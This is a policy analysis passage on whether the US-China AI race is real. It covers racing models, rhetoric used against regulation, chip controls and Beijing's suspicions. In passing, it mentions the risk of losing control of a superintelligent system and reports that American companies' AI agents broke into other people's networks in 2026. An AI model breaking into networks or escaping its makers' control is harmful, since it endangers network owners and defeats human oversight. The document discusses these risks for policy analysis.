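It would help to know how long a lead lasts. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to be worth much. They cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which the companies could use to train their own. They accept that America has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, but that lead depends on factories and skills that are hard to copy. If they are right about AI, the prize is closer to 3 than to 5. An AI that could rapidly improve itself might change this, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it.

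It also matters how much of the danger falls on the country that races. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions common among people who want America to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational and want above all to survive. But a system that could defeat a nuclear power would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a rival that expected such a system might attack the data centres before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a "trust dilemma", like the game with a payoff of 3, in which each races only if it expects the other to.

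Their argument depends on loss of control being reasonably likely, but they take no position on how likely it is. A government that considered the danger remote could accept the rest of their argument and still value the prize at 5.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result. In its model, the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe harms everyone, so the harm cancels out when each player compares moving now with waiting, and the players race however large the harm is. This resembles the game with a payoff of 5. The harm cancels out only if it is equally likely whoever moves first. If a careful winner is less likely to cause the catastrophe, its size affects the players' choices again.

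The choice of game affects what an agreement has to do. With a payoff of 3, each country only needs to see that the other is being careful, so inspections or other verification could solve the problem. With a payoff of 5, a country that knew its rival was careful would still want to cheat, so an agreement would also have to punish cheating or make it less profitable.

Real governments also choose more than once. If each could see the other begin to race and respond within weeks, a government would gain less by secretly racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma case for racing, and one of its main objections is that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

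### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams competing to build the first powerful AI would cut back on safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some number μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.

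The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to a rival. When e is at its maximum of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or total safety (s = 1) if the formula gives 1 or more. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), s is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero. With five teams at maximum enmity, it is 80%.

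More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities. The risk rises because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

The model does not include a team's beliefs about its rival's precautions, but its payoffs suggest how those beliefs would matter. A team that expects its rival to take no precautions must treat the rival's victory as a disaster, worth 0, which is also the value a team with maximum enmity gives it. On this reasoning, believing that China ignores AI risk would push an American developer to take fewer precautions, much as hatred of China would.

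The finding about information concerns capabilities, so it doesn't support hiding safety practices. It may not hold for capabilities either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In this model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The results may differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other afterwards.

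### The risks of race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined both AI races and the language of racing. They assume that the language can itself do harm, though they accept that it also reflects real changes, such as China's national ambitions and companies' competition for researchers. They conclude that both the narrative and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They do not measure how often talk of a race has had these effects.

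Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, questioning whether the race exists. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based on a paper he co-wrote, he calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". The article's evidence is that China's AI Plus plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that Beijing has not brought the country's computing power under central control, as a serious state project would require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also says China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

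This is good evidence about the Chinese state's goals but weaker evidence about companies' goals, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. It also does not show that China is careful, because a country can neglect the dangers of AI without racing towards superintelligence.

### The China argument in American decisions

Politicians and lobbyists often cite China when they oppose rules for AI, which shows that they expect the argument to work. Showing that it caused a decision would require more evidence, such as records of what officials said in private or a policy that changed when officials changed their view of China.

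#### State laws

In 2024, opponents of California's AI liability bill, SB 1047, warned on a website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site. The governor vetoed the bill, but his veto message gave a different reason, that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. The lobbying may have influenced him, but his message is not evidence that it did.

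The argument failed more clearly the following year, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group who called the ban "important in the race against China". The same argument appeared in advertisements. The Senate removed the ban from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety laws despite the administration's opposition.

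#### Federal rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the industry's leading trade group told a Senate hearing in 2023 that excessive regulation would undermine the United States. At another hearing in May 2025, a Republican and a Democratic senator both spoke of beating China, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

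China also appears in these debates as a country with too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes a speaker who warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Opponents of American rules can therefore argue that America can't risk having rules because China has none, or that rules would be un-American because China has many. Since these opposite claims lead to the same recommendation, the recommendation probably doesn't come from beliefs about China.

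The revocation of Biden's executive order is a clearer example of a reason given after the decision. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the release of DeepSeek's R1 model showed that Trump "was right to rescind" the order, because it had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But R1 cannot have caused the revocation, because Trump had promised it during his campaign and carried it out on the day R1 came out.

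Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly accepted a safety risk for the sake of speed when he ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of systems. According to Arbel and Tokson, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

#### Chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, but Chinese companies adapted with more efficient models and better software.

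The evidence that rivalry drove these controls is fairly good. Transformer cites Axios reporters who wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China", and that officials calculated every move to keep China from winning. These conversations are better evidence than speeches because officials have less reason to speak for effect in them.

However, these officials feared Chinese power, so they would have had the same reason to withhold chips even if China had tested every model perfectly. The administration's determination to stay ahead of China also did not stop it from requiring American developers to report their safety tests.

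The goal of beating China has been used to justify banning sales of AI chips to China and, under Trump, allowing sales of the same chips, so the goal does not explain much by itself. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which wanted to sell the chips, said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

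#### Choosing a side

In August 2026, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries and regions that had signed an American statement on AI cooperation in June. According to The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, the draft says membership of Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, "cannot be held alongside" membership of competing initiatives. The draft does not name China, but an American official confirmed that it refers to China. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* notes that only Kazakhstan is known to have joined both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

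The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials planned to send it or whether they might change it first. Its reported aim is to deny China resources for building advanced AI, which again would make sense whether or not Chinese developers were careful. But if Washington went ahead, countries that buy AI from both China and the United States would find it harder to help them agree on common safety tests.

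#### How much does the belief explain?

The historian Niall Ferguson makes the boldest causal claim. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a few companies and one between two superpowers. He argues that the superpowers' race largely explains why Washington has not regulated the companies' race, and that regulating it requires an agreement with China, according to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026).

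This is too strong, since California has regulated frontier developers without any such agreement. Ferguson may still be right about strict rules, because California's are mild. But American companies would have commercial reasons to resist strict rules even if China did not exist, and Trump thinks the danger is small anyway.

Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The article grants that some who warn about China sincerely believe what they say. It has a point of view too, since Transformer's main funder focuses on catastrophic risks and also funded two of the think tanks behind the chip controls.

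### The case for acting on suspicion

When misplaced trust could do great harm, the burden of proof falls on those who want to trust China, so a government can hedge without proving that China is reckless. In the game with a payoff of 3, it should race unless it is at least two-thirds confident that China will be careful. Few people in Washington could honestly claim to be that confident, because Chinese companies publish little about their safety tests and the state can silence anyone who reports an accident.

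China also has a motive to encourage caution in others. NIPP, an American defence policy think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. China would have this motive however sincere its scientists are. The motive is a good reason to discount speeches in Shanghai, but a weaker reason to discount Chinese rules that slow Chinese companies.

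A less familiar defence is that speed could make the world safer. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines whether the greater danger is the race or the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could help stability by shortening that period. But it would also leave less time to test the models and set up inspections.

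#### A lead that pays for caution

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more careful reason for staying ahead. In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argued that democracies with a clear lead could use part of it to understand how their models work before building much more powerful ones, but that two countries at the same level could not risk the delay. He therefore supports chip controls as a way to gain time for safety.

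The game shows why this could work. Suppose a lead lets America slow down for a few months without losing much, which raises its payoff from 0 to 1.5 when it is careful and China races. Care is then worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), which is at least as much as racing when p is 1/3 or more. Without the lead, p would have to be at least 2/3.

Amodei wants the lead for other purposes too, which changes how Beijing sees it. In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries could share in the benefits by becoming democracies, or else face a superior military. Katzke and Futerman point out that this gives China a clear reason to fear an American project. A Chinese government that expects to face that military has less reason to be careful,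 even if the Americans plan to use some of their lead to work on safety.

Someone also has to decide to use the lead for caution. The lead belongs to several competing American companies, and a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the real race to AGI is between them. An eight-month American lead over DeepSeek gives Anthropic little room for caution if OpenAI is a few weeks behind. Unless a law or an agreement makes the companies slow down together, they are likely to use up the lead competing with each other.

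How America gets its lead also matters. Chip controls slow China without requiring American companies to hurry. Removing safety rules at home might also extend the lead, but it gives up the caution that the lead was supposed to make possible. Graylin, who reported on Chinese regulators' attitudes in Shanghai, grants in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Washington's concerns are genuine, but doubts that it should combine maximum acceleration with maximum denial of chips. Amodei's argument supports denying China chips, but not accelerating American AI. Anthropic also profits when its Chinese competitors are short of chips, though this doesn't refute his argument.

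#### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

A policy based on suspicion is easier to defend if it changes when the suspicion proves wrong. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one. Worries about a catastrophe persisted right up to the first test, in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, and its scientists had never come close to a bomb. The fear had been reasonable when the programme began, but by 1945 the project had other justifications, including the war with Japan, and enough momentum to continue without it.

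*Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that supporters of racing commonly claim China would race whatever America did. If that were certain, diplomacy would be useless and racing would carry no risk of provoking China. But the claim is a prediction about how Beijing responds to American behaviour. It also protects their view from evidence, because America cannot test the prediction while it keeps racing.

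### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials and commentators are also suspicious of Washington, and most often accuse it of containment. The Chinese embassy said actions like the draft letter "will only stifle global AI advances". In Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble*, the trade specialist Li Yong accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market and suppress China's AI. State newspapers seldom print the opposite view, but the letter's reported purpose was to deny resources to China.

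Some Chinese writers extend the suspicion to AI safety itself. The Tsinghua CISS essay, for example, linked America's focus on existential risk to the influence of its technology companies. When an American official says that Chinese open models are dangerous and the answer is an American lead, Chinese readers can easily conclude that the official is using safety to win market share for American companies. American lobbyists similarly suspect China of using safety concerns for its own advantage. Transformer quotes the head of a policy group funded by Meta who said that American politicians calling for more AI regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

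China seems to accuse America of recklessness less often than of containment, though its state security minister came close when he warned that Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's infrastructure. A Chinese official could support the charge by pointing out that American companies' agents broke into other people's networks in 2026, that Trump refused to slow development, and that Hegseth ranked speed above alignment. An official who judged America only by these events would put the chance that America will be cautious well below two-thirds, and so would advise his own government to race.

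Arbel and Tokson think talk of an AI race can be self-fulfilling, because each country's spending convinces the other that the threat is real. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry from a collection of essays published at Cambridge.

American rhetoric about an AI race has probably made work harder for Chinese safety advocates, but it has not silenced them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025 when the White House published its AI strategy, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's complaint at one meeting, and in the following year TC260 still strengthened its guidance on loss of control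 and Xi raised the subject in public.
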